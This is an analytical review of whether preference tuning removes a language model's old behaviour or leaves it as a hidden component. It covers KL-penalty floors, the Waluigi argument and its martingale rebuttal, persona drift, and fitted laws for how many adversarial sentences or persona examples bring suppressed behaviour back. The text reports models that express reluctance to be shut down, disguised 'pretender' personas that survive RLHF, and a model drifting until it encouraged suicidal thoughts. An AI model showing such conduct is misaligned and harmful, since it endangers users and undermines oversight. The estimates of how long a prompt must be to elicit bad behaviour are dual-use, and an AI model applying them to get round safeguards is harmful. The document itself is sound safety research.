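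The only change is that each prompt now has its own Z. This matters a lot for long prompts, because the insults in a pasted transcript no longer use up any of the penalty. Only the model's next response is scored, so a rude one loses as much reward after a hundred insults as after none.

The floor now applies to one response at a time. Each response keeps at least e^(−Δ/k) of its probability, so a conversation with n responses keeps at least e^(−nΔ/k). If Δ/k is 20, the floor for ten responses is e⁻²⁰⁰. The limit on the total divergence rises to nΔ/k, so the models can differ as much at the hundredth response as at the first. The true weight of the starting model also falls towards zero as conversations lengthen, as long as that model always has at least some fixed chance of responding well.

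Suppose all good responses earn one reward, all bad responses earn another, and the difference between the two rewards divided by k is 5. The table shows how often the tuned model misbehaves after prompts that make the starting model misbehave at various rates.

| Starting model misbehaves | Its log-odds | Tuned model's log-odds | Tuned model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.9 | −7.9 | 0.04% |
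| 50% | 0 | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| 95% | +2.9 | −2.1 | 11% |
| 99% | +4.6 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 99.9% | +6.9 | +1.9 | 87% |

If long prompts raise the behaviour to at most 95% in the starting model, it levels off near 11% in the tuned model. If one score had covered the whole conversation, with the same total penalty of 5, the behaviour would also reach 95% in the tuned model once the penalty had faded.

A level of 11% would depend on where the starting model levels off, so it would not mean that tuning had created a lasting barrier. If a longer prompt raised the starting model from 95% to 99.9%, the tuned model would rise from 11% to 87%. On the log-odds scale, per-response scoring predicts parallel curves for the two models, while whole-text scoring predicts curves that meet. A plateau measured in a tuned model is therefore hard to interpret without the starting model's curve.

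The two cases differ in whether the reward a text can lose is capped. If a whole-text score subtracts one point for every insult, without limit, each further insult lowers the score as much as the first, and the tuned model behaves as it would under per-response scoring. Conversely, a model that receives one bounded score at the end of a long task is closer to the whole-text case, even if developers call the entire task a single response.

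#### Within a single response

A single response is a text with one score, so the whole-text argument applies to its tokens. The total divergence over all the tokens is at most Δ/k on responses drawn from the starting model. If every continuation of a harmful opening earned the lowest reward, the optimum would leave the model's predictions after that opening unchanged. Perfect training would then change mainly the first few tokens of a harmful answer, which is the pattern Qi and colleagues found.

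After a harmful opening, a response that breaks off and refuses would probably get a higher reward than one that carries on. Suppose the starting model breaks off 1% of the time, and the difference in reward adds 5 to the log-odds of breaking off. The optimal model would then break off 60% of the time. If the difference added 20, it would break off almost every time. So if a tuned model usually carries on, either its reward favoured breaking off only slightly or training missed the optimum. Lyu and colleagues support the second explanation with their account of why later tokens receive weak updates.

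### What the optimum leaves out

#### Small errors in training

The starting model can survive as a component under the tuning objective, but the objective barely rewards preserving it. Removing a component of weight w from P\* lowers the quantity being maximised by about k·w. With k = 0.1 and w = e⁻²⁰, the drop is two ten-billionths of a point on a reward scale two points wide, which is too small for any real training run to detect.

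Part of the reason is that the penalty uses D(P‖B), which averages over what the tuned model writes, so a text it has stopped writing adds nothing. The floor limits the opposite divergence, D(B‖P), which averages over what the starting model would have written. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to its best performance, used that version as the reference, and continued training for 100 steps with values of k up to 1. Raising k greatly reduced D(P‖B), but D(B‖P) fell much more slowly.

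Training that stayed close in the second direction could still lose the component. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose divergence from an ideal mixture is at most η, averaged over text from the mixture. On text from a component of weight w, the predictor's total error can exceed the ideal predictor's by around η/w, and they prove that errors of this order occur for some components.

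Their construction starts with an opening that has a probability of one in 485 million under the mixture but is certain under one component. After that opening, it replaces the next 485,000 predictions, each for a single binary digit, with coin flips. This adds at most 0.001 bits of error on average, because the mixture so rarely produces the opening. Averaged over all components by weight, the extra error is of order η. A tuned model could therefore be nearly perfect on ordinary text and still depart from the formula's prediction after a long, abusive transcript. The error could make it better or worse than the optimum.

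There is also direct evidence that real training misses the optimum. With a pass/fail reward, the optimum never lowers the probability of a passing answer. Given many attempts at a problem, an optimally tuned model should therefore succeed at least as often as its base model. Dymetman cites several studies in which tuned models did better than their base models with one attempt but sometimes worse with many. Training must have discarded some correct answers even though the reward favoured them. It could discard unwanted behaviour in the same way.

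Dymetman attributes this loss to the limits of what a network can represent. If no setting of the weights gives P\* exactly, training can only reach an imperfect distribution, and a small k favours those that pass most often. In an example with five possible outputs, one distribution passes 98% of the time but puts nearly all its probability on one output, while another passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the starting model's proportions. A small k favours the first. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) adds that a model can learn which response is best long before it learns the right probabilities for the other responses, which include the behaviour that matters for long prompts.

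In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss the wider hypothesis that a model tuned with RLHF still predicts text, but under some condition that earns a high reward. They consider this plausible but uncertain, partly because of mode collapse. A tuned model can settle on one well-rewarded way of responding and drop others that are just as good, whereas the optimum of the tuning objective would keep them all.

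#### Unbounded rewards and weak penalties

The floor on the fraction of its probability that each text keeps depends on a limit to how low the reward can go. Fan requires only an upper limit on the reward for the optimum to exist. Each text then keeps some probability, but there may be no minimum fraction that holds for every text. With k = 0.1, a text that scores 100 points below the best keeps as little as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of its former probability, and one that scores 200 below keeps as little as e⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The starting model could then have zero weight as a component of the tuned model.

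Hubinger and colleagues recommend a bounded reward because it limits how far tuning can move a model from its pretrained distribution. This limit also means that tuning can't completely remove a behaviour at the optimum. To eliminate one behaviour while preserving the model's general abilities, a developer would need a reward that has no lower bound for that behaviour but has one for all others.

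Developers also use much weaker penalties than the example assumes, or none. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used k = 0.001, and that the training method DAPO drops the penalty. With k = 0.001 and a reward between 0 and 1, the formula gives a floor of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At 5 nats per sentence, a prompt of about 200 sentences could still overcome it under whole-text scoring, but training seems very unlikely to preserve a component that small.

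Some developers keep the penalty but repeatedly replace the reference model with the latest tuned model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that n rounds of tuning this way have the same optimum as one round with k divided by n. Five rounds at k = 0.1 would lower the floor from e⁻²⁰ to e⁻¹⁰⁰.

Without a penalty, nothing in the objective favours keeping any of the old behaviour. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the share of bad responses during training with unreliable rewards. In its model, the share goes to 0 or 1 without a penalty and settles in between with any penalty. But actual training stops after a limited number of steps, so a behaviour can survive training for reasons other than a penalty, as the cheating did in the experiments of He and colleagues.

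According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference model is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model. The floor then applies to that model's behaviour, so a behaviour that supervised fine-tuning had already made rarer starts from a lower probability.

### How the starting model limits what tuning can teach

If tuning redistributes the starting model's probabilities, how likely a behaviour is before tuning should affect whether tuning can make it common. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing that probability directly. They chose a harmless behaviour, writing out a film quotation word for word. They made a boosted version of each model by fine-tuning it on the quotation, and a suppressed version by training it to make the quotation less likely. They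 then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for producing the exact quotation.

| Model | Boosted version, before and after | Unmodified version, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% |

In 10,000 samples, all four suppressed versions still produced the quotation 0% of the time. Models that already produced it a few per cent of the time learned to produce it nearly always, while those that produced it less than 1% of the time mostly failed to.

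The failures occurred because training fell short of the optimum. At the optimum, a reward of one point with k = 0.1 would add 10 to the log-odds, which would take Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to about 99%. The model reached only 10% because reinforcement learning trains on responses that the model itself writes, and it rarely wrote the quotation. With partial credit for responses that resembled the quotation, the same model reached 48.8%.

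The same pattern appeared on a competition mathematics problem. The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved it 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10.2%, and also rewarding correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The model's successful solutions often combined partial steps in new ways. Redistribution is therefore compatible with learning to do something the starting model almost never did, provided that the reward credits small improvements along the way.

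The suppressed model never gave the correct answer to this problem under either reward. But when the reward gave credit for steps, the model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the score for completing all five rewarded steps without the right answer, or for giving one particular near miss. The model may have recovered most of the reasoning while the final answer stayed suppressed. The experiment used one quotation and one problem, and each mathematics result came from 128 samples, so the thresholds may not apply to other behaviours.

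If the training prompts are short questions, a bad response that appears only after hundreds of insults will never come up during preference fine-tuning, so the tuning will never penalise it.

### Prompts that training never used

The formula for per-response scoring applies only to prompts that occur in training, because the objective is an average over those prompts. For any other prompt, the model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

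Another experiment by Clay and colleagues suggests that training can mainly affect the subject it covers. They gave a version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, random rewards on just 100 mathematics prompts. After about 400 steps, its accuracy on a test of school mathematics had fallen from 86% to about 32%. Its scores fell much less on tests of general knowledge (from about 65% to 62%) and following instructions (from 79% to 77%). When they used 10,000 prompts from a mixture of subjects instead, performance collapsed on all three tests. Random rewards damage a model instead of teaching it preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

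If preference tuning is similarly local, its penalty could be weaker after prompts very unlike the training prompts. Suppose tuning lowers the log-odds of a bad response by 5 on ordinary prompts, but by only 1 after a long, abusive transcript. If that transcript gives the starting model a 95% chance of a bad response, the tuned model's chance would be 87%, rather than the 11% it would be with the full reduction. The behaviour would return despite per-response scoring, and explaining its return would not require a surviving component or a gradual build-up of evidence.

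Developers can reduce this risk by including such transcripts in training. Li and Teng use their bound to justify adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks. If the training error η stays the same, making a kind of text a thousand times more common in training lowers the limit on the extra error, η/w, by a factor of a thousand.

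## Whether a tuned model slides back without being pushed

A transcript full of insults can bring back a suppressed behaviour because someone chose text typical of that behaviour. A different claim is that a tuned model returns to its old behaviour on its own if a conversation goes on long enough, even when the user stays polite. People often confuse the two claims because both make long conversations look risky. The mixture formula supports the first claim, but under its assumptions the second is mostly false.

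### The Waluigi argument

The best-known argument that a tuned model slides back without being pushed is Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Nardo treats a language model as a mixture of characters and says the text so far gives each character more or less weight. Nardo calls a character who really has the desired trait a luigi, and one who has the opposite trait but may pretend otherwise a waluigi, after the Nintendo characters.

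Nardo first argues that asking for a luigi also makes a waluigi more likely. Rules tend to appear where people break them, and stories that introduce a hero usually introduce an opposite. Describing a character also takes much more information than reversing one. If a description picks out one character in a billion, it takes 30 bits. Adding that the character is only pretending might take another five, so the pretender has a probability of about 1 in 32 given that description. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023), a reply on the same forum, objects that this shouldn't hold for simple traits such as kindness. A model has already learned what unkindness is from its pretraining text, so tuning it to be kind would not make unkindness easier to find.

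The argument so far concerns only the waluigi's starting weight. Explaining the slide takes a further argument, the collapse conjecture. Suppose that a luigi is always polite and a waluigi is rude in 10% of replies. A polite reply is nearly as likely from the waluigi as from the luigi, so it supplies only 0.1 nats of evidence for the luigi. A rude reply is impossible for the luigi, so it permanently reduces the luigi's weight to zero. Polite replies can never completely rule out the waluigi, so Nardo concludes that long conversations end with the waluigi.

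As evidence, Nardo links to another post's list of examples in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became rude or rebellious, and observes that it never became friendly again in them. Because the list includes only bad behaviour, it can't show how often polite conversations turn bad. The examples do suggest that rudeness persists once it has started, but we would expect the same from any mixture of polite and rude characters, even without a slide towards rudeness.

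### Pretenders under RLHF

Nardo also claims that RLHF can't remove waluigis and may make the problem worse. A waluigi that gives approved answers throughout training earns the same reward as a luigi, so training doesn't favour either one.

The formula for the optimum of KL-penalised tuning supports the first half of this claim, because texts with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. Suppose that 90% of a model's weight is on good characters, 9% on openly rude ones and 1% on perfect pretenders. If tuning eliminates the openly rude characters, the good ones have 98.9% of the weight and the pretenders 1.1%. The pretenders survive, but the good characters still have 90 times their weight, and the total weight on bad characters has fallen from 10% to 1.1%.

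A character that only pretends to be polite could survive fine-tuning even if it sometimes slips. If it has a weight of 1% and is rude in 1% of its replies, it would produce a rude reply about once in every 10,000 replies from the model. A training run with one reply to each of 31,000 prompts would contain only about three of these, and they would be just as rare in ordinary use.

Nardo relies on two other pieces of evidence for the claim that RLHF makes matters worse. In a study by Perez and colleagues, models with more RLHF more often expressed some worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down. This shows that tuning can increase an unwanted behaviour, but the raters may have rewarded such answers, which would explain the result without a pretender. The second piece of evidence is a report that RLHF makes models more likely to get stuck in repetitive patterns, but a commenter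 pointed out that the models in that report had not been trained with RLHF. Another commenter asked how training could strengthen a pretender relative to a good character if the two never behaved differently during training. Nardo suggested that characters become deceptive when they see others eliminated, but training adjusts one set of weights and contains no population of characters that could watch each other.

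### Why the expected weight stays constant

The first comment on the essay pointed out a mistake in the collapse argument. Each polite reply makes the waluigi a little less likely, which lowers the chance that the next reply will be rude. If that chance stayed the same, a rude reply would be certain to come eventually. The table follows a model that starts with a 1% weight on a waluigi who is rude in 10% of replies.

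| Polite replies so far | Weight of the waluigi | Chance that the next reply is rude | Chance that a conversation has turned rude by this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 0.035% | 0.65% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.88% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 0.99% |

The chance that the conversation ever turns rude is at most 1%, the waluigi's starting weight, no matter how long it lasts. This is because updating the characters' weights after every reply gives the same distribution over conversations as picking one character at the start and keeping it.

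The general result takes one line to prove. Suppose that a component Q has weight w after the text so far. If the model's next sentence is t, the new weight is w·Q(t)/P(t), and the model writes t with probability P(t). The expected new weight is therefore

Σ P(t) · w·Q(t)/P(t) = w · Σ Q(t) = w.

In the first row of the table, the waluigi's weight has a 0.1% chance of jumping to 100% and a 99.9% chance of slipping to 0.901%. The average is still exactly 1%. Nardo is right that the two kinds of change differ in size, but the large jumps are rare enough that the small declines cancel them out.

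Q's weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, and this limits how often it can climb. Let p be the chance that the weight ever reaches one half, and suppose each conversation stops if it does. The average weight at the stopping point can't exceed the starting weight w, and it is at least p/2, so p is at most 2w. If w is e⁻²⁰, the weight will reach one half in at most about one conversation in 243 million, however long the conversations run. But five well-chosen sentences from a user could raise it to 99%.

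Nardo accepted in a later comment that the transitions "aren't inevitable". Nardo's follow-up, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, states the martingale result for a model with an unlimited context window.

### When the result fails

The proof assumes that the model is a mixture, that it writes all the text by sampling from its own probabilities, and that all of that text stays in its context. Real conversations break each of these assumptions to some extent.

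A user's messages aren't sampled from the model's distribution, so the average change in a component's weight need not be zero. Users can also shift the weights unintentionally. A distressed or playful message may be more typical of conversations in which nobody behaves like an assistant, and would then raise the weight of the components for such conversations.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the model loses the oldest text and any evidence in it about which character is speaking. One commenter imagined a window of ten replies and even starting odds between a luigi, which is always polite, and a waluigi, which is rude half the time until its first rude reply and always rude after that. Ten polite replies reduce the waluigi's weight to 1 in 1,025, but it can't fall any lower because each new polite reply pushes out an old one. The chance of a rude reply therefore never falls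 below 1 in 2,050, so one must eventually come. Every reply after that is rude, so the window always contains a rude reply and the luigi never returns.

This restores Nardo's conclusion in principle, but the wait can be very long. In the same example, the average wait is about two million replies with a window of 20 replies. If the waluigi starts with a weight of e⁻²⁰ instead, the average wait is at least 485 million replies, whatever the window's length. A model may also get stuck in another state first. Nardo's follow-up notes that a model with a limited window also rarely leaves a state in which it endlessly repeats a phrase.

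**Altered probabilities.** Software often uses a setting called temperature to sharpen or flatten a model's probabilities before drawing a token. If each reply in the example is simplified to one choice between polite and rude, a temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the chance of a rude first reply from 0.1% to about one in a million. The waluigi's expected weight after that reply falls to 0.90%. A temperature of 2 raises the chance of a rude reply to 3.1% and the expected weight to 3.9%. Sharper sampling helps a mostly polite model stay polite, but it would also make a model that had already turned mostly rude less likely to recover.

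Even in a perfect mixture with constant weights, a model's behaviour can change during a conversation because the components themselves can change. For example, if 20% of a model's long conversations start politely and turn rude around the fiftieth reply, the weight of that component is 20% throughout, but the share of rude replies rises from almost nothing to 20%. The long-run share depends on how often the model's text turns rude and how often it turns polite again. If a polite conversation has a 0.1% chance of turning rude at each reply, and a rude one has a 10% chance of recovering, about 1% of replies will be rude in the long run. If the chance of recovery is also 0.1%, the figure is 50%.

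Fiction contains villains who reform as well as villains who are exposed, and Nardo's commenters disagreed about which kind of turn is more common. Training can change which is more common in a tuned model. Practice at recovering from bad replies should reduce their long-run share, even if it does nothing to prevent the first one.

A network only approximates the updates of an ideal mixture. Another comment suggests that a model may keep track of one large piece of evidence more easily than many small ones. If so, a single rude reply would have its full effect while fifty polite ones would count for less than they should, and the model would drift towards rudeness. The essay and comments include no measurements of whether this happens.

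### When the model's good replies count against the user

Wolf and colleagues analyse a conversation in which the user tries to bring out the bad component and the model replies to each message. If the user asks for a racist statement and the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the prompt for the next turn. The good component R is much more likely than the bad component Q to produce a refusal, so each refusal adds to the original odds in favour of R that the user has to overcome.

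Theorem 3 gives a total length that is enough. Over n turns, with aᵢ sentences in the model's i-th reply, the user's messages need to contain

(1/d) · ( log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4 ) + Σ [ (d′/d)·aᵢ + (σ/d)·√(n·aᵢ/δ) ] + n

sentences. The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The sum covers the model's replies: its first part offsets the average evidence they supply for R, and its second part allows for replies that supply more than average. The final n counts one openly bad sentence per turn, for the same reason as the extra 1 in Theorem 2.

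Wolf and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat with a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable, and estimated that d was about 20, d′ about 30 and σ² about 50. With w = e⁻²⁰ and ε = δ = 0.1, two sentences are enough in a single prompt. Over five turns with four-sentence replies, the formula gives 61 sentences, or about 12 per message. As before, fewer might be enough.

Suppose a user writes one bad sentence, which adds 20 to the log-odds of Q, and the model replies with a four-sentence refusal, which subtracts 120. The log-odds of Q are now 100 lower than before the conversation started. In this setting, a tuned model that begins well doesn't slide back as it talks, but becomes harder to push towards Q.

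This protection depends on Q being openly bad. The theorem requires Q to score badly after every prompt, so a polite reply is strong evidence against it. Nardo's waluigi is polite 90% of the time, and a polite reply counts against it by only 0.1 nats. A long record of good replies can therefore nearly rule out an openly bad Q but is only weak evidence against a well-disguised one. The limit of 2w applies to both, provided the model writes all the text.

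### Tuning as the selection of a persona

In a later version of Nardo's picture of a model as a mixture of characters, tuning selects a persona the model learned in pretraining. On this view, a base model can continue text in the voice of many kinds of speaker, and tuning makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. The others remain available. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a version of this view from the writer nostalgebraist, who argued in 2025 that the assistant is a fictional character that tuning doesn't fully define, so patterns from pretraining and from inconsistent examples of assistants fill the gaps.

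The most detailed evidence comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over its answers, then looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default persona lay almost at the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default persona's average activation and the average for the other roles.

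Pushing a model's activations along this axis changed its behaviour. The researchers tested 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, which the models usually played while identifying themselves as AI. A small push away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on the role fully, and a larger one often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

To find out whether this structure existed before tuning, Lu and colleagues ran the tuned Gemma model's answers through its base model. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models, so the base model already represents the differences between these roles. This fits the view that tuning selects among them. But the tuned model wrote the answers, so the test doesn't measure how often the base model would produce such an assistant itself. Steering experiments on base models add a little support, since the axis mainly promoted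 helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

Tuning may also do more than select an existing voice. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is an amalgam of many character types, so tuning may have combined several voices into one that no pretraining text contained. The old voices could then survive as components of the new one.

### Drift in long conversations

Researchers use the term "persona drift" for several kinds of change in long conversations, not all of which are a return to old behaviour. Li and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found that it drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suggested that the cause was attention decay, in which the instructions at the start have less influence on each new reply as the conversation grows. The paper also cites Yan and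 colleagues (2024), who found that models gradually stopped following constraints set by users and returned to their default way of responding.

When a model drifts from a persona set by a prompt, such as a pirate, it moves back towards the tuned assistant's ordinary behaviour, not towards the base model's. Attention decay wouldn't weaken preference tuning in the same way, because tuning is stored in the weights and not at the start of the conversation. The decay could weaken a developer's opening instructions to behave well, but also an abusive passage that a user pasted in early on.

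The self-chat result also counts against treating real models as ideal mixtures. An ideal mixture would keep using the opening instructions as long as they remained in the window. Since the model wrote all the later text itself, the expected weight of the assigned persona should have stayed constant, but the persona faded within a few rounds.

Lu and colleagues studied drift away from the assistant persona, which bears more directly on whether a tuned model slides back. They tracked models' positions on the Assistant Axis during conversations with simulated users. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models near their default position. When users made emotional disclosures or pressed the models to reflect on their own workings, the models reliably drifted away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.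 Keeping its activations within their normal range on the axis reduced the harm.

Lu and colleagues write that tuning "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona, but the drift depended on the subject of the conversation. Long coding conversations did not produce it, which suggests that the users' messages pushed the model and that length alone was not the cause. The users were not trying to make the model misbehave, and their messages need not have resembled the harmful replies that followed. Polite users can therefore bring out bad behaviour even if the model does not slide back by itself.

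Very long coding sessions do produce some drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots at 12 points in a session and asked the model 25 test questions at each. The main session had 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps by the coding agent. Another model graded the answers from 0, for drifted, to 3, for fully assistant-like. Across 23 models, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points, so some models changed considerably and others hardly at all or slightly in the other direction. The scores measure whether a model still sounds like an assistant, so a terse answer may score low without being harmful. Even the largest gap could also be an effect of the files, error messages and program output in the session, which the model didn't write.

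To test for the slide directly, researchers could have a tuned model write both sides of many conversations from harmless openings, with its probabilities unaltered and the whole text kept in the context window. If a suppressed behaviour became more common as the conversations grew, they would still need to compare that increase with how often similar conversations turn bad in the pretraining text, because a model that had learned this pattern accurately would reproduce it even if no component gained weight on average.

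## Whether tuned models converge to the old behaviour as prompts lengthen

On the mixture view, a tuned model should behave like its bad component once the prompt contains enough text of the kind that component produces. Several tuned models have shifted this way in tests, sometimes after only a few sentences. It is less clear whether the old behaviour returns in full, and a model without a bad component could shift in the same way.

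### A first measurement on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a component from the model, so they made stand-ins by fine-tuning copies of it, each on 450 statements expressing one undesired behaviour, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. Each stand-in generated passages of bad text, and the researchers prompted the chat model with the first sentence of a passage, then the first two, and so on.

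After each sentence, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the stand-in's and the chat model's predictions for the next eight tokens. For disagreeableness, the divergence fell in roughly a straight line over the first three sentences. They also drew 32 replies from the chat model at each point in ten passages and judged each reply by its first sentence. After one sentence of bad text, every reply was still good. The replies turned bad after about three sentences, which is also where the fitted line reaches zero. Individual replies either showed the behaviour or tried to avoid it, as we would expect if the model were drawing from two components.

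### Why a stand-in is weaker evidence

The falling divergence shows that the chat model learned to predict the stand-in's text. A true component would produce this result, but so would a general ability to continue the style of a prompt. If a model is given three pages by a novelist who first published after its training ended, its predictions will move towards that novelist's habits, although no component of the model represents that novelist. Wolf and colleagues argue that a stand-in should resemble a true component if the training text included similar material. That is plausible for disagreeable text, but it doesn't show how much weight the component kept after tuning.

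The measurements also conflict with the weight the researchers inferred from them. If the stand-in were a component with weight w, Hutter's proven bound for any mixture would limit the sum of the divergences over successive sentences to log 1/w. Wolf and colleagues instead used the divergence before the first sentence to estimate log 1/w. The table assumes that this first divergence is 18 nats, the bottom of their reported range, and compares a straight-line fall in divergence with a true mixture in which every sentence supplies exactly 6 nats.

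| Sentences read so far | Divergence, straight-line fall | Divergence, mixture with w = e⁻¹⁸ and d = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 36 | 18 |

In the mixture, the divergence stays close to d and then drops suddenly at the turn. The straight line starts falling at the first sentence, which looks more like evidence that fades, with 18 nats from the first sentence, 12 from the second and 6 from the third. These add up to 36 nats, so the stand-in's weight could be at most e⁻³⁶, about 66 million times smaller than the fitted value. Wolf and colleagues warn that their fitted values are approximate, because the stand-in is not a true component and their formula gives only an upper bound. The turn after three sentences is a direct observation and doesn't depend on the fit.

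Whether the chat model turned depended on the format of the text. The researchers trained stand-ins in two formats, and the model turned in only one. In the other, it kept avoiding the bad behaviour, and the divergence for disagreeableness stayed at about 20 nats per sentence. At that rate, each further sentence divides the stand-in's maximum possible weight by another 485 million. A model that responded only to content would have behaved similarly in both formats. The mixture view can explain the difference if the bad component consists of text in one format. The bypass view can also explain it if only one format produces an internal state in which the bypass fails.

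### Evidence per sentence before and after tuning

Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the base version of Llama 2 13B and estimated d at between 1 and 2, about a fifth of its value in the chat model. The base model began giving bad replies after a single sentence, and the share of bad replies rose smoothly. The researchers suggest that RLHF may make a bad component rarer but easier to distinguish from the rest of the model.

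The two changes can cancel, because the number of sentences needed to reach even odds is about (log 1/w)/d. If a bad component has a weight w of e⁻⁴ in the base model, or about 1 in 55, and d is 1.5, reaching even odds takes about 2.7 sentences. If tuning cuts the weight to e⁻²⁰ and raises d to 7.5, it still takes about 2.7 sentences. With d unchanged, it would have taken about 13.

Tuning could raise d just by making the rest of the model better behaved, because a rude reply would then be stronger evidence for the bad component. If the bad component is rude in 90% of replies and the rest of the model in 10%, a rude reply provides log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 nats, of evidence for the bad component. If tuning lowers the 10% to 0.01%, the same reply provides 9.1 nats.

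The fivefold difference is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers tested the two models in different formats. They tested the base model in the format that had failed to bring back the old behaviour in the chat model, since the other format relies on features of the chat version. The estimates of d also come from the slopes of fitted lines, and the tuned model's line has to be steeper if its divergence starts much higher than the base model's and both reach zero within a few sentences. Wolf and colleagues leave the idea as a conjecture, and testing it would require in-context curves for both versions of a model on the same text.

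### A law for in-context curves

An in-context curve shows how the probability of a behaviour changes with the number of examples of it in the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured many such curves for tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and fitted them with a single formula.

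Their main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set had a different target persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that fit the persona, followed by a new question. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the questions, so a model can't succeed by repeating one word. The researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the model instead of sampling replies.

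They also varied a second influence, activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model runs. The vector is the model's average activation on prompts that end with the persona's answer minus its average on prompts that end with the opposite answer. They multiplied this vector by a steering strength, m, before adding it. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

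#### How the formula arises

The derivation applies Bayes' rule to two hypotheses, the persona and the model's default behaviour. If every example in the prompt fits the persona and supplies the same amount of evidence, the log-odds of the persona rise in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier measurements had found that real models learn from additional examples more slowly than this, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by a discount that shrinks as a power of N. The total then grows as Nˢ, with s below 1. Wolf and colleagues allow for the same kind of slowdown, in which the n-th example supplies evidence in proportion to 1/nᵃ, and s equals 1 − a.

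For steering, the researchers assume that the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, and that the log-odds rise in proportion to how far the activation lies along that direction. Each added copy of the vector then changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the prompt contains. Together these give

log-odds = b + a·m + g·Nˢ

where b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and g sets how much evidence the examples supply. Steering acts like a change in the starting odds, and examples act like evidence. With s = 1 and no steering, the formula matches that of a mixture with constant evidence.

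The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N\* = ( −(b + a·m) / g )^(1/s)

If g = 1, s = 0.5 and m = 0, a starting log-odds of −5 needs 25 examples, and −10 needs 100. If a is also 1, steering with m = 2 reduces the 25 examples to 9, and m = −2 increases them to 49.

The next table shows how the crossover depends on s when g is 1 and there is no steering.

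| Starting log-odds b | s = 1 (constant evidence) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 examples | 25 | 625 |
| −10 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| −20 | 20 | 400 | 160,000 |

Lowering a behaviour's starting odds helps much more when the evidence fades. With constant evidence, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer may lengthen the prompt needed to bring it back by only a sentence or two. With g = 1 and s = 0.5, the same change moves the crossover from 25 examples to 142. If s is small enough, the crossover may lie beyond the context window. A million-token window holds about 25,000 exchanges of 40 tokens each, enough to reach the crossover for every entry in the table except the last.

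#### How well it fits

The formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation with the measured probabilities of 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. It also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B followed the same formula but began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula also fitted a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news.

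Moderate steering moved the in-context curves left or right, as the formula predicts. Beyond a strength that varied between personas, the model's answers instead approached 50–50 even after long prompts, so it no longer acted consistently as either the persona or the default assistant. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini. The researchers suggest that these models may not represent the persona as a single direction, or that their method didn't find that direction.

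### What the curves show about convergence

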